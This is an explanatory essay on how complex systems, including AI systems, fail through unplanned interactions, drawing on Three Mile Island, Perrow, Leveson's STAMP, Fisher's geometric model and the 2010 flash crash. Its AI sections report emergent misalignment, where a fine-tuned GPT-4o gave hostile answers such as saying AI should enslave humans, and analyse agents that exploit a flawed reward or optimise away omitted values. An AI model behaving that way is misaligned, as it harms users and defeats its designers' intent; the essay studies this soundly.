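# Why complex AI systems fail through unplanned interactions, and how to design them to fail safely

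## How can a system fail when no part is broken and nobody means harm?

An interaction failure is a harmful outcome that arises from how a system's parts affect one another and that no single part's behaviour explains. In a component failure, by contrast, one part does not meet its specification, as when a pump seizes or a program contains a bug. Sociologists and safety engineers have studied interaction failures since about 1980, first in nuclear plants, chemical works and aircraft, and later in software and artificial intelligence (AI). Their work relies on the idea of emergence, which is behaviour of a whole system that nobody can predict by examining its parts one at a time. A small case from online bookselling shows how an interaction failure happens.

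### A biology book for $23 million

In April 2011 two sellers on Amazon, profnath and bordeebook, each listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91. Michael Eisen, a biologist whose laboratory wanted a copy, followed the two prices and worked out the rule behind each, as he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. About once a day, profnath's program set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

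Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. After *n* rounds, a price was 1.2684ⁿ times its starting value. Ten rounds multiply a price by about 10.8, which raises bordeebook's opening price of $2.2 million to the peak that Eisen saw on April 18.

| Round | profnath ($ million) | bordeebook ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 2.79 |
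| 2 | 2.78 | 3.54 |
| 5 | 5.68 | 7.22 |
| 10 | 18.65 | 23.70 |

Neither rule makes prices keep rising on its own. Against a rival with a fixed price, profnath's program would have settled a fraction of a percent below that price, and bordeebook's 27 percent above it. Prices climbed because each program took the other's output as its input. This is a feedback loop, a chain of effects that loops back to strengthen or weaken the first one. Here, prices rise without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1 and sink towards zero if it is below 1. If bordeebook had added 0.1 percent instead of 27, the product would have been 0.9993 and the book's price would have slowly fallen.

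Both programs followed their owners' instructions, and both instructions make commercial sense. Eisen supposed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. He thought bordeebook probably had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings, and needed a markup to cover buying the book elsewhere if an order came in. Those motives are his guess, though the multipliers held for the whole week he watched. Neither program checked whether the resulting price was reasonable. On April 19 somebody noticed, and profnath's price fell to $106.23. Bordeebook's followed to $134.97, still 1.27 times as much. If both rules had kept running from there, the price would have passed $23 million again in 51 rounds.

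### Four causes of harm

Harm from an automated system can have four causes, each with a different remedy. After a component failure, engineers repair or replace the part. In misuse, a person uses a working system to do harm, and the remedy is to control who can do what with it. An AI system may also competently pursue a goal its developers did not want, in which case they need to look at how they trained it. After an interaction failure, engineers change a connection between parts, or a limit on what the parts may do together.

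*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies the study of industrial disasters to AI, describes a mild case of a system given the wrong goal. Developers built a model to find the patients most in need of extra care, and measured need by each patient's past healthcare costs. In the United States, less is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because cost was the wrong target.

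One event can combine several causes. Once Eisen and his acquaintances could predict the booksellers' prices to the fifth digit, they started to think of ways to exploit them. Doing so would have added misuse to a failure caused by interactions. More often, a part does break, but the break explains only a little of the damage. A useful test is to ask what the fault would have done if everything around it had been in its usual state. If it would have been only a nuisance, interactions explain the rest of the damage.

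### Three Mile Island

The accident that gave the field its best-known theory is roughly a case of a system failing with no part broken and nobody meaning harm. At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, a crew at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was clearing clogged resin from one of the machines that purify feedwater. This water carries heat out of the reactor's cooling circuit by turning to steam. Water had probably leaked into the air system that operates the machines' valves. The valves closed and the feedwater pumps stopped. The safety system shut down the turbine at once, as its designers intended.

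The reactor's coolant could now shed much less heat. It expanded, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened at the top of the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling circuit. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and halted the fission. Radioactive by-products in the fuel still produced about 6 percent as much heat as before, enough to ruin the core if nothing removed it. Three emergency feedwater pumps started, but a closed valve on each of their two lines blocked the water. Staff had shut both valves for a test two days earlier, and investigators never established why they were shut that morning. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights. An operator found the valves and opened them after eight minutes. The delay did little physical harm but took up the operators' attention.

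The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A panel light showed that the electric power used to open the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), cooling water was pouring out as steam and the staff did not know.

The operators could see the water level in the pressurizer, and it was rising. Two large emergency pumps had started to push in about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so within the first five minutes of the accident they stopped one pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute. Water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed more water into the pressurizer and raised the level again, so the operators drained off still more coolant. This was another feedback loop,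 this time involving people, because the core appeared fuller to them as it lost water.

More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes. Nobody closed a backup valve until two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. More than half the core melted. The small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

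The sociologist Charles Perrow counted four failures in this sequence. Three had happened before, and he thought the plant's staff would have easily handled any of the four on its own. The regulator, the NRC, listed six potential human, design and mechanical failures in *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident. The difference matters less than it may seem, because people can divide the same events into failures in different ways, and both lists include several contributors to the accident.

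### Complexity and coupling

Perrow had written a paper on the plant's organisation for the presidential commission on the accident. He found no coherent theory of accidents in engineering or social science, and set out to develop one. The resulting book, *Normal accidents* (1984), traces such events to two properties of a system: interactive complexity and tight coupling.

Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in unplanned or hidden ways. Perrow's later summary, *Accidents, Normal*, lists its signs. Parts sit close together or share a connection, one control does several jobs, feedback loops are common, and operators have to infer the state of the system from indirect readings. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is interactively complex, since a problem in one stage can show up in the other. Perrow calls an assembly line linear,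 because a stoppage in the middle has no surprising effect on a station near the end.

Tight coupling means there is little slack or time between parts. Steps must follow in a fixed order, without delay, and only one method works. Trouble in one part then reaches others before anyone can step in, and may cause a cascade, in which each failing part overloads the next or sends it wrong information. The two properties vary separately, and Perrow placed familiar systems on a chart with one axis for each.

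| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing, trade schools | Universities, welfare agencies |

A dam can fail catastrophically, but engineers understand how. A university produces unexpected interactions all the time and survives them, because a colleague can take an absent teacher's class and a dean can reverse a bad decision next month. Only systems in the top right cell combine surprising interactions with no time to work them out. The booksellers' programs were loosely coupled by this standard, because each round of repricing took about a day, which gave a person ample time to check the price and reset it.

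A system's position on the chart can change, as when air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes put more room between aircraft. Perrow also saw a conflict that design does not easily remove in plants that are both complex and tightly coupled, the top right cell of the chart. They need central command because the response must be fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system, but they also need control by the operators on the spot, who alone can make sense of an odd combination of small faults.

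Neither axis has a unit of measurement, so a system's place on the chart is a matter of judgement. The word "normal" has also caused confusion. Perrow meant that such accidents belong to the nature of the system, and he thought them rare, far rarer than accidents from component failure. Whether they are also inevitable is disputed, largely because people disagree about what safeguards can do. Perrow did not apply the label to the Chernobyl explosion, the gas leak at Bhopal or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, because he thought designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes that they could have avoided. Later writers have been less strict, and have used Chernobyl as an example even though it is a poor one on Perrow's own account. *Viewpoint* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023), an essay that applies the theory to AI, presents Chernobyl as unfolding much as Perrow had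 outlined, and Kroll and colleagues use it as their main example of sound components that made an unsafe whole.

### Safety as a control problem

Perrow's accidents start with small failures that combine. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also considers accidents in which no part fails. One example in her paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) is a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser that carried off the heat. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor,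 and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, its relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the air.

Every component met its specification, including the software, so more reliable parts would have made no difference. The order to "hold everything still" is sensible when a plant is in a steady state, but dangerous in the short interval after the catalyst goes in and before the cooling catches up. Nobody had written a rule linking the catalyst flow to the cooling flow. Leveson places the error in the design of the system as a whole, which means that people could have found it, but not by inspecting the gearbox, the valve or the program separately.

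*Perrow's `System Accidents'*, a short commentary on aviation safety, points out that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part. If so, every interaction failure is a component failure of the interface, and the distinction between the two seems to be only a matter of labeling. But a part fails only when it violates a specification, and at the English reactor nobody had specified what the two flows should do together during a fault. The objection is still useful to designers because it suggests that each interface needs its own specification and test.

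Leveson's general account is called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Its basic unit is a constraint, a limit on behaviour that must always hold, such as a maximum pressure in a vessel. Constraints are enforced by controllers, which may be programs, operators, managers or regulators. Each controller acts on a picture of the current state of what it controls, and corrects that picture from feedback. Accidents happen when nobody has imposed the constraint that mattered, when the rule for choosing actions is wrong, or when the picture no longer matches the facts. At Three Mile Island, the operators thought the reactor was full of water when it wasn't. The two booksellers had imposed no constraint on price, and a ceiling of $500 in either program would have stopped the climb.

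On this view, safety differs from reliability because it is an emergent property of the whole system. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability by testing the valve, but its safety depends on what it is attached to. A component that is safe in one plant may be dangerous in another.

Safety constraints can also become inadequate without anyone changing them. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst pellets and gave off gas. When liquid in a neighbouring vessel rose too high, an automatic device shut the line to the flare, the outlet for waste gas, to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas. Pressure then rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor exploded.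 All the protective devices had worked as designed. Designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, and earlier tests had shown this. But the catalyst's composition had changed over the years, and nobody had repeated the tests.

Perrow's chart identifies kinds of system that deserve suspicion, and he advises abandoning the worst of them, scaling them back, or rebuilding them with simpler interactions and more slack. STAMP gives an engineer something to look for inside a particular system, but it is so broad that "inadequate control" describes nearly every accident once it has happened, including one in which a valve simply breaks. Its ability to explain past accidents is therefore weak evidence for it, and the better test is whether analysts who use it find hazards before anyone gets hurt.

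### Why AI systems are candidates

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) classes AI systems as complex systems, which cannot be understood by examining each part separately.

An AI model learns most of its behaviour from data, and there is often no full specification of what it should produce. This makes it hard to define when the model, as a component, has failed. Bianchi and colleagues call this property incompleteness, meaning that a model works up to some level of performance on material like its training data and may do badly on other material. They add that older translation programs worked in separate steps, with a check after each that could catch an error before it reached the next step. A single network now does the whole job without those checks.

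A company can run the same model in many places at once, so an input that causes one copy to make an error will tend to do the same to the rest. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts fail together because they share a weakness. Ordinary software already shows how large such failures can be. Kroll and colleagues recall the faulty data update to a popular security program that in 2024 halted computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. The update was a component fault, but its effects were widespread because so many machines ran the same program and so much else depended on them.

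Speed makes coupling tighter. Bianchi and colleagues observe that if a person and a model have the same error rate, the faster of the two makes more errors in a given time. Speed also leaves less time to correct them. The booksellers' 51 rounds would take about seven weeks at one a day. Two programs that followed the same rules but repriced every second would finish them in less than a minute, and nobody would have a chance to notice.

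Shared tools create connections that no one planned. Bianchi and colleagues cite children who ordered toys through Amazon's voice assistant without their parents' knowledge. The speech recognition, the shop and the credit card all worked, but nothing limited who could spend money. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation step to loosen such couplings. The problem grows with agents, which are AI models that take actions through tools over many steps. Two agents that edit the same file or draw on the same budget affect each other even if they never exchange a message. In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues still classed AI as complex but loosely coupled, because few products fed one model's output into another, and they expected the coupling to tighten. That classification is out of date now that agents are widely used.

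These features also limit what a test of a model can establish. The "AUC" (area under the curve) in the title of Kroll and colleagues' paper is a standard score for how well a model separates one class of cases from another. They argue that such scores, like benchmarks for bias, robustness and alignment, measure only a component. Good results are necessary, but they don't establish that the deployed system is safe. The same is true of a filter that screens a model's output, because the filter is another component with its own interactions.

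Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew of the hazards before disasters and did not act, for organisational, political and economic reasons. They reject the view, common in writing on this subject, that disasters are freak products of unforeseeable interactions. Three Mile Island partly supports them. Water had leaked into the same valve controls at least twice before. High temperature readings on the relief valve's drain pipe were a sign of an open valve, but the operators had grown used to them because some valve there normally leaked a little. However, Perrow reports that the plant's designers had not conceived that steam in the reactor could produce a misleading water level. An organisation that had dealt with every known fault would probably have escaped this accident, though its operators would still have had no warning that the gauge could mislead them.

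## Why would unplanned effects be harmful more often than helpful?

At Three Mile Island, steam that nobody had planned for raised the reading on a water gauge and misled the operators. Another unplanned interaction might have helped them, since such interactions aren't harmful by definition. The usual argument that they are mostly harmful has three premises. First, only a small share of the ways to arrange a system's parts produce a working system. Second, an unplanned effect changes the arrangement in a way unrelated to the system's purpose. Third, most changes to a working arrangement produce one that doesn't work.

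A panel of 20 two-way switches has 1,048,576 settings, and if a machine runs on 1,000 of them, a setting picked at random works about once in a thousand tries. But an accident starts from a setting that works and flips a switch or two, and the neighbouring settings may mostly work or mostly fail. So the small number of working settings doesn't show on its own that accidents are usually harmful. That also depends on how large the change is and how well the system was set up beforehand. The biologist Ronald Fisher worked out in 1930 how both matter for mutations.

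### Fisher's geometric model

Fisher described an organism with *n* measurable traits as a point in *n*-dimensional space. One point in that space, the optimum, is the best combination of traits for the environment, and fitness falls with distance from it. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction. If the organism starts at distance *z* from the optimum, the mutation helps when the organism ends up closer than *z*.

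The chance of that follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The move has a part *a* that points at the optimum and a part that goes sideways. The new squared distance is (z − a)² + (r² − a²), or z² − 2za + r². This is smaller than z² only if *a* is larger than r²/2z, because the part that points at the optimum has to make up for the sideways part, which always takes the organism further away.

In many dimensions, a random move is almost entirely sideways. The useful part averages zero, and its typical size (standard deviation) is only r/√n. Dividing the threshold r²/2z by that size gives x = r√n/2z. The chance of improvement is then about 1 − Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve lying below *x* standard deviations. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2016) gives the same result for large *n*.

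If an organism is at distance z = 10 from its optimum and a mutation has size r = 2, then r/z is 0.2. For the mutation to help, the part of the move directed toward the optimum has to exceed 4/20, or 0.2.

| Traits (*n*) | Typical size of the useful part | *x* | Chance that the mutation helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.02 |

The mutation is the same size in all three rows. With 400 traits, it is harmful 98% of the time because there are many more ways to make things worse than better.

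The starting distance from the optimum matters as much. With 100 traits and a mutation of size 2, the chance of improvement is 0.02 at distance 5, 0.16 at distance 10, 0.46 at distance 100 and 0.496 at distance 1,000, approaching one half but never passing it. A badly adapted organism therefore has an almost even chance of gaining from a random change. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* notes that at the optimum itself, every mutation is neutral or harmful. So the model only supports the claim that unplanned effects are harmful more often than helpful for systems that somebody has already tuned well. Shrinking the mutation also brings the chance back towards one half. Pianka, in *Fisher's Model*, repeats Fisher's comparison with a microscope, in which a very fine adjustment is as likely to sharpen the image as to blur it,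 and a coarse one nearly always blurs it.

Later biologists extended the model from single mutations to several by assuming that their effects on a trait add up, and this produces something very like an interaction failure. Suppose a trait is 10 units below its best value and each of two mutations raises it by 12. Either one alone leaves the trait 2 units too high, which is a large improvement. Both together leave it 14 units too high, which is worse than having neither. Geneticists call it sign epistasis when one mutation changes another from helpful to harmful, or from harmful to helpful.

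Hwang and colleagues calculated that such reversals become less likely for a random pair of mutations as the number of traits, *n*, grows. They warn against treating *n* as a general measure of complexity, since even an organism with one trait can have a complicated pattern of good and bad combinations. More dimensions make a single random change more dangerous, but they do not make every kind of unpleasant surprise more common.

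### Does the model fit an AI system?

Applying this to AI is an analogy. Nobody has measured *n*, *r* or *z* for a deployed AI system, and the probabilities above are not estimates for one. Large blind changes to well-tuned systems with many requirements usually do harm, and this general pattern might carry over to AI, though that depends on several assumptions.

Fisher's mutations have no direction, but Pianka points out that many changes in an organism's surroundings do. Predators and prey evolve in ways that harm each other, partners in a mutually useful relationship tend to help each other, and competitors can do either. Software has equivalents of all these. A person who probes a chatbot for weaknesses is more likely to harm it than a random change would be, and a programmer who adapts one service to work smoothly with another is more likely to help it, so in both cases tiny changes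 no longer have even odds of helping or harming.

The original model also lets every mutation affect every trait. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019), a review of such models, describes how this assumption produces a "cost of complexity", in which the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as one over the number of traits. The slowdown is smaller if the organism is modular, so that a mutation affects only some of its traits.

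We can use the formula to calculate how much modules can help. The organism in the earlier example has 400 traits and is at distance 10 from its best point. If a mutation shifts each trait it touches by about 0.1, one that touches all 400 has a total size of 2 and helps with probability 0.02. Suppose the traits are instead divided into 16 modules of 25, each contributing equally to the distance. A mutation confined to one module then has size 0.5, the module is 2.5 from its own best point, and the probability of improvement rises to 0.31.

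All of that gain comes from the smaller total change. If the mutation kept its full size of 2 within one module, the chance would still be 0.02. Hwang and colleagues describe both rules and report that a fixed effect per trait seems to fit real organisms better. Which rule fits a software fault depends on the fault. A value in the wrong unit may do less damage if fewer programs read it, whereas a process that consumes a fixed amount of memory can do just as much damage inside one module.

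The argument also assumes a single, fixed optimum. The classical result is that complex organisms take smaller steps than simple ones towards a fixed optimum. *Fisher's geometric model with a moving optimum* finds that they take larger steps when the optimum moves, because useful mutations are rarer in complex organisms and the gap can widen before one appears. The demands on AI systems also change. A model that suited its users two years ago may now be far enough from what they want that a blind change has a fair chance of helping. There may also be many good designs, in which case a shift away from the present one could end up near another.

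Finally, the model measures the size of a change by its effect on traits, whereas an engineer usually sees the edit that caused the effect. Deleting one character can stop a whole program. The reassuring result about small changes therefore applies only when a small edit has a small effect on behaviour. In tightly coupled systems, small edits often have large effects.

### Goals that leave something out

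Mutations are random, so some are beneficial by luck. A system that optimises a goal can do more harm than random changes would to whatever the goal omits. Strictly, this is a failure caused by a wrong goal, but it bears on the premise that unplanned effects are unrelated to a system's purpose, because here the harm results from how the system pursues its goal.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about this. In its model, people value *L* attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources constrain how much of them they can have at once. The designer gives a machine a goal that mentions only *J* of the attributes, fewer than *L*, and the machine maximizes that goal within the constraint.

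Their example is a service that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the goal because they are easier to measure. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the service starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and the other two at 7 each. If the machine raises revenue and engagement equally and lowers the other two equally, the totals change as follows.

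| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score on the goal | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest total value | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| Highest score | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimisation raises both the score and total value, so someone who checked the service halfway would conclude that the goal was good. The score then keeps rising while total value falls below its starting level.

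Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the machine settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the goal is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could lower one of them further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the goal includes, and score higher. This result alone doesn't imply disaster, because the lowest possible value might be tolerable, as it is in the table.

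Their main theorem gives two conditions for an unlimited loss. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Mathematically, for every level of value *u*, the possible states worth at least *u* form a compact set, which here means one that is closed and does not stretch to infinity. The second is that some attribute outside the goal can fall low enough. If both conditions hold, optimising any fixed goal of this kind eventually brings total value below any chosen level *u*.

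The proof starts from the state with the highest score on the machine's goal among all possible states worth at least *u*, which compactness guarantees exists. From there, lowering an attribute that the goal omits frees resources to raise one that it includes. This increases the score, so some possible state scores higher than every state worth *u* or more. A machine that keeps approaching the highest possible score must therefore reach states worth less than *u*. The proof does not depend on how the machine searches, so a better algorithm would not avoid the result.

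The theorem's conclusion can fail without the compactness condition. Suppose people value two attributes by their sum, and the constraint caps that same sum at 10. The machine can move everything from one attribute to the other without any loss, because each unit given up allows an equally valuable unit of the other. Losses arise when successive trades get worse, either because people value extra units of an attribute less or because each extra unit requires giving up more of the other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern, with some technical conditions, is enough for the theorem to apply.

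I would expect the assumption of shared, scarce resources to be the weakest point in practice. 

Some neglected values do not compete with the goal. A recommender that raises the quality of engagement may also improve its community's well-being, but the model excludes this possibility because every attribute draws on the same budget. The theorem also concerns a fixed goal, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people who regularly revise the goal can restore the gains if the machine acts slowly enough for them to react.

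A goal that omits nothing can also do damage if it is slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a reward that gives a little credit for reaching a useful intermediate state as well as the final goal. Suppose the final goal earns a large reward *M*, but the agent can collect it only once every 200 steps because it has to get back into position. It then averages *M*/200 per step. If it stays at the intermediate state and earns *M*/20 per step, it does ten times better, so it never goes on to the final goal. Optimisation here turns a small error in the reward into a complete failure at the task, whereas in Fisher's model a small error is nearly harmless.

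### Roads, predators and interest rates

People also support this claim with examples. A city builds highways to relieve congestion, and the extra room attracts new drivers until the traffic is as bad as before. A park brings in a predator to control an invasive species, and it eats native animals too. A central bank lowers interest rates to encourage growth, and investors take bigger risks and inflate a bubble. A new drug kills most of a pathogen and leaves the resistant strains to multiply. Hendrycks writes more generally that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects.

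Unlike Fisher's random mutations, the drivers, investors and microbes in these cases respond to the intervention. They adjust in ways that benefit themselves, which often works against whoever intervened but can also do some good. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, people grew careless when cases fell and cautious when they rose, so each infected person kept passing the virus to roughly one other. This feedback weakened official measures, but it also slowed worsening outbreaks.

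One objection is that the argument is circular. If "complex" means hard to understand, then "complex systems are hard to control" is close to true by definition. A definition avoids this problem if it relies on features that an observer can check before any failure, such as the shared connections and feedback loops on Perrow's list. It is then an open question whether systems with those features surprise their operators more often. The objection still applies to anyone who calls a system complex because it has just failed.

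Critics also complain that the examples stop after one attempt. The city can add a toll after building its highway, and the doctor can try a combination of drugs after the first drug. People can learn from each failure what to try next. This is a fair objection to the conclusion that such systems are beyond control, but it doesn't refute the claim that unplanned effects are more often harmful, because later attempts don't change how the first one turned out. How much the first failure matters depends on whether anyone can recover from it.

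In isolation, a neural network may not resist control the way a market does, because its artificial neurons, unlike drivers and microbes, have no interests of their own. But once the network is in use, it is part of a wider system that includes customers, competitors and other programs, and many of these adapt. For example, as soon as a company adds a restriction, users look for wording that gets around it.

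The choice of examples is a more serious weakness than any of these. They are not a random sample of interventions in traffic, wildlife or finance, so they show that harmful side effects happen in many fields, but not that they outnumber helpful ones.

### Surprises in language models

Emergent misalignment is the best-known unpleasant surprise from training a language model. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, including saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave essentially none. *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026.

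This looks like strong support for the claim, because changing one narrow skill made behaviour worse across subjects the experimenters had not touched. But a second experiment complicates it. When the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a class on security, training on the same code produced almost no hostile answers. The effect evidently required more than insecure code, and seems to have depended on the implied character of an assistant that would slip such code to an unsuspecting user. A team at OpenAI later linked the effect to patterns inside the model that correspond to a "toxic" character, and largely reversed it with a few hundred good examples.

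If that reading is right, the side effect was unplanned but far from random, because the model generalised from the bad conduct in its training data to more bad conduct. The same tendency should then turn good training into unplanned benefits, and there is at least one clear case. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions, using examples that were almost all in English. With very little training for either task, the model also followed some instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although it sometimes replied in English to a question in another language.

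The two cases also fit the part of Fisher's model about starting position. GPT-3 was poor at following instructions, so it had a lot of room to improve by chance. GPT-4o had already been through extensive training in good conduct, so a push in a new direction could make it much worse. Two cases are too few to test a theory, and Betley and colleagues chose training data that was harmful to begin with. A fair test would take many ordinary training runs, list in advance the behaviours that each run was not meant to change, and count how many got better and how many worse.

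### Which surprises people report, and how much they cost

Counts of known incidents cannot replace that test, because people report good and bad surprises at different rates. Suppose 1,000 unplanned effects occur, half helpful and half harmful. If people report one in five of the harmful effects and one in 50 of the helpful ones, the record will contain 100 harms and 10 benefits, even though the two were equally common.

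There are good reasons to expect harmful surprises to be reported more often than helpful ones. They lead to complaints, investigations and sometimes lawsuits, while a helpful surprise may go unnoticed, or the system's owners may start to rely on it and forget that nobody planned it. Some bias also runs the other way, because companies like to announce abilities that their models picked up without special training and have reasons to keep quiet about embarrassing failures. Nobody knows how these biases balance out, so a list of accidents is good evidence of how systems fail but poor evidence of how often unplanned effects are harmful.

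For safety, the size of the harm often matters more than the number of harmful effects. If nine in ten unplanned effects save a company $100 each and the tenth costs it $2,000, then 1,000 such effects save $90,000 and cost $200,000. The company loses $110,000 overall, even though most of the effects were helpful.

Fisher's model can separate the two quantities. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* uses a version in which performance is minus half the squared distance from the optimum. A random change of size *m* lowers performance by m²/2 on average, wherever the organism starts, so a change of size 2 causes an average loss of 2. With 100 traits, individual results typically differ from that average by 2 when the organism starts at distance 10 from the optimum, and by 200 when it starts at distance 1,000. Far from the optimum, gains and losses are almost equally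 common, and the average loss is tiny compared with the variation.

Close to the optimum, the possible losses are also larger than the possible gains. At distance 10, the best change of size 2 improves performance by 18 and the worst reduces it by 22. At distance 2, the best change improves it by only 2 and the worst reduces it by 6. The exact numbers depend on the assumed curve, but the imbalance is more general, because a system that already does nearly everything people want has little left to gain. An unplanned effect in a program that controls a reactor's cooling can at best make the plant run slightly more efficiently, but at worst it can destroy the plant.

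## What have accidents in deployed automated systems shown?

A detailed account of one accident can show how a small disturbance grew, although a list of accidents cannot show how often unplanned effects do harm. Three accidents in automated systems are unusually well documented, and in all three most of the machinery was following its instructions. They are a stock market crash that lasted minutes, an outage at a company that carries a large share of the web's traffic, and a power cut that stranded driverless taxis in San Francisco.

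### The flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices were already down more than 4 percent. They fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The SEC, which regulates US stock markets, investigated this "flash crash" together with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

Their joint account begins at 2:32 p.m. New York time, when a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts for about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company owned shares and wanted protection in case they fell. It instructed a program to sell the contracts at 9 percent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, but set no minimum price and no minimum time over which to sell them.

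Tying sales to volume makes sense on most days, because heavy trading usually means that many people are ready to buy. But volume was a poor guide to demand that afternoon. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and seldom hold much for long, bought some of the first contracts and within minutes were selling them again, often to one another. The regulators found that in the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

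All of that trading counted as volume. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, this rule sets a target of selling about 900 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 30,000, the target rises to 2,700, even though nobody new wants to own any. The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes and completed the order in about 20. When the same company made an earlier sale that took account of price and time as well as volume, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

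Other traders spread the fall from futures to shares by buying E-minis, which had become cheap compared with the shares in the index, and selling the shares. By 2:45:28, buyers' waiting orders for E-minis had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. CME Group, which runs the exchange, told investigators that just before then the price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, normally a quarter of a point, reached 6.5 points.

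An automatic rule then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had written the rule to prevent stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level, from triggering one another in a cascade. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The market reopened with an auction at about 1,056.5 points and then rose by more than 40 points. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its price before the drop.

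Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The pause probably helped the E-mini, since it gave buyers time to return and the recovery began as soon as it ended. But the price had also become very attractive by then, and one event is not enough to determine how much each factor mattered.

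### Who caused the crash?

In *Crash Cart* (2010), his statement on the joint report, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit". Five years later US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so that other traders misjudge how much people want to buy or sell. The CFTC alleged that on the day of the crash Sarao's program kept $170 million to $200 million of false sell orders in the E-mini market for more than two hours, and that he switched it off shortly before the steepest part of the fall. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

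His false orders may well have made a volatile market worse. However, he spoofed the same market on many other days, and no crash followed. Any effect the orders had on May 6 depended on the large sale and the shortage of buyers.

Economists also disagree about the high-frequency traders. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade, and the account behind it, on that day and the three days before. They compared the high-frequency traders' purchases and sales with price movements second by second and found that the relationship did not change during the crash, though it did for a slower group of intermediaries. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts during the four days, less than a tenth of what the fund was selling.

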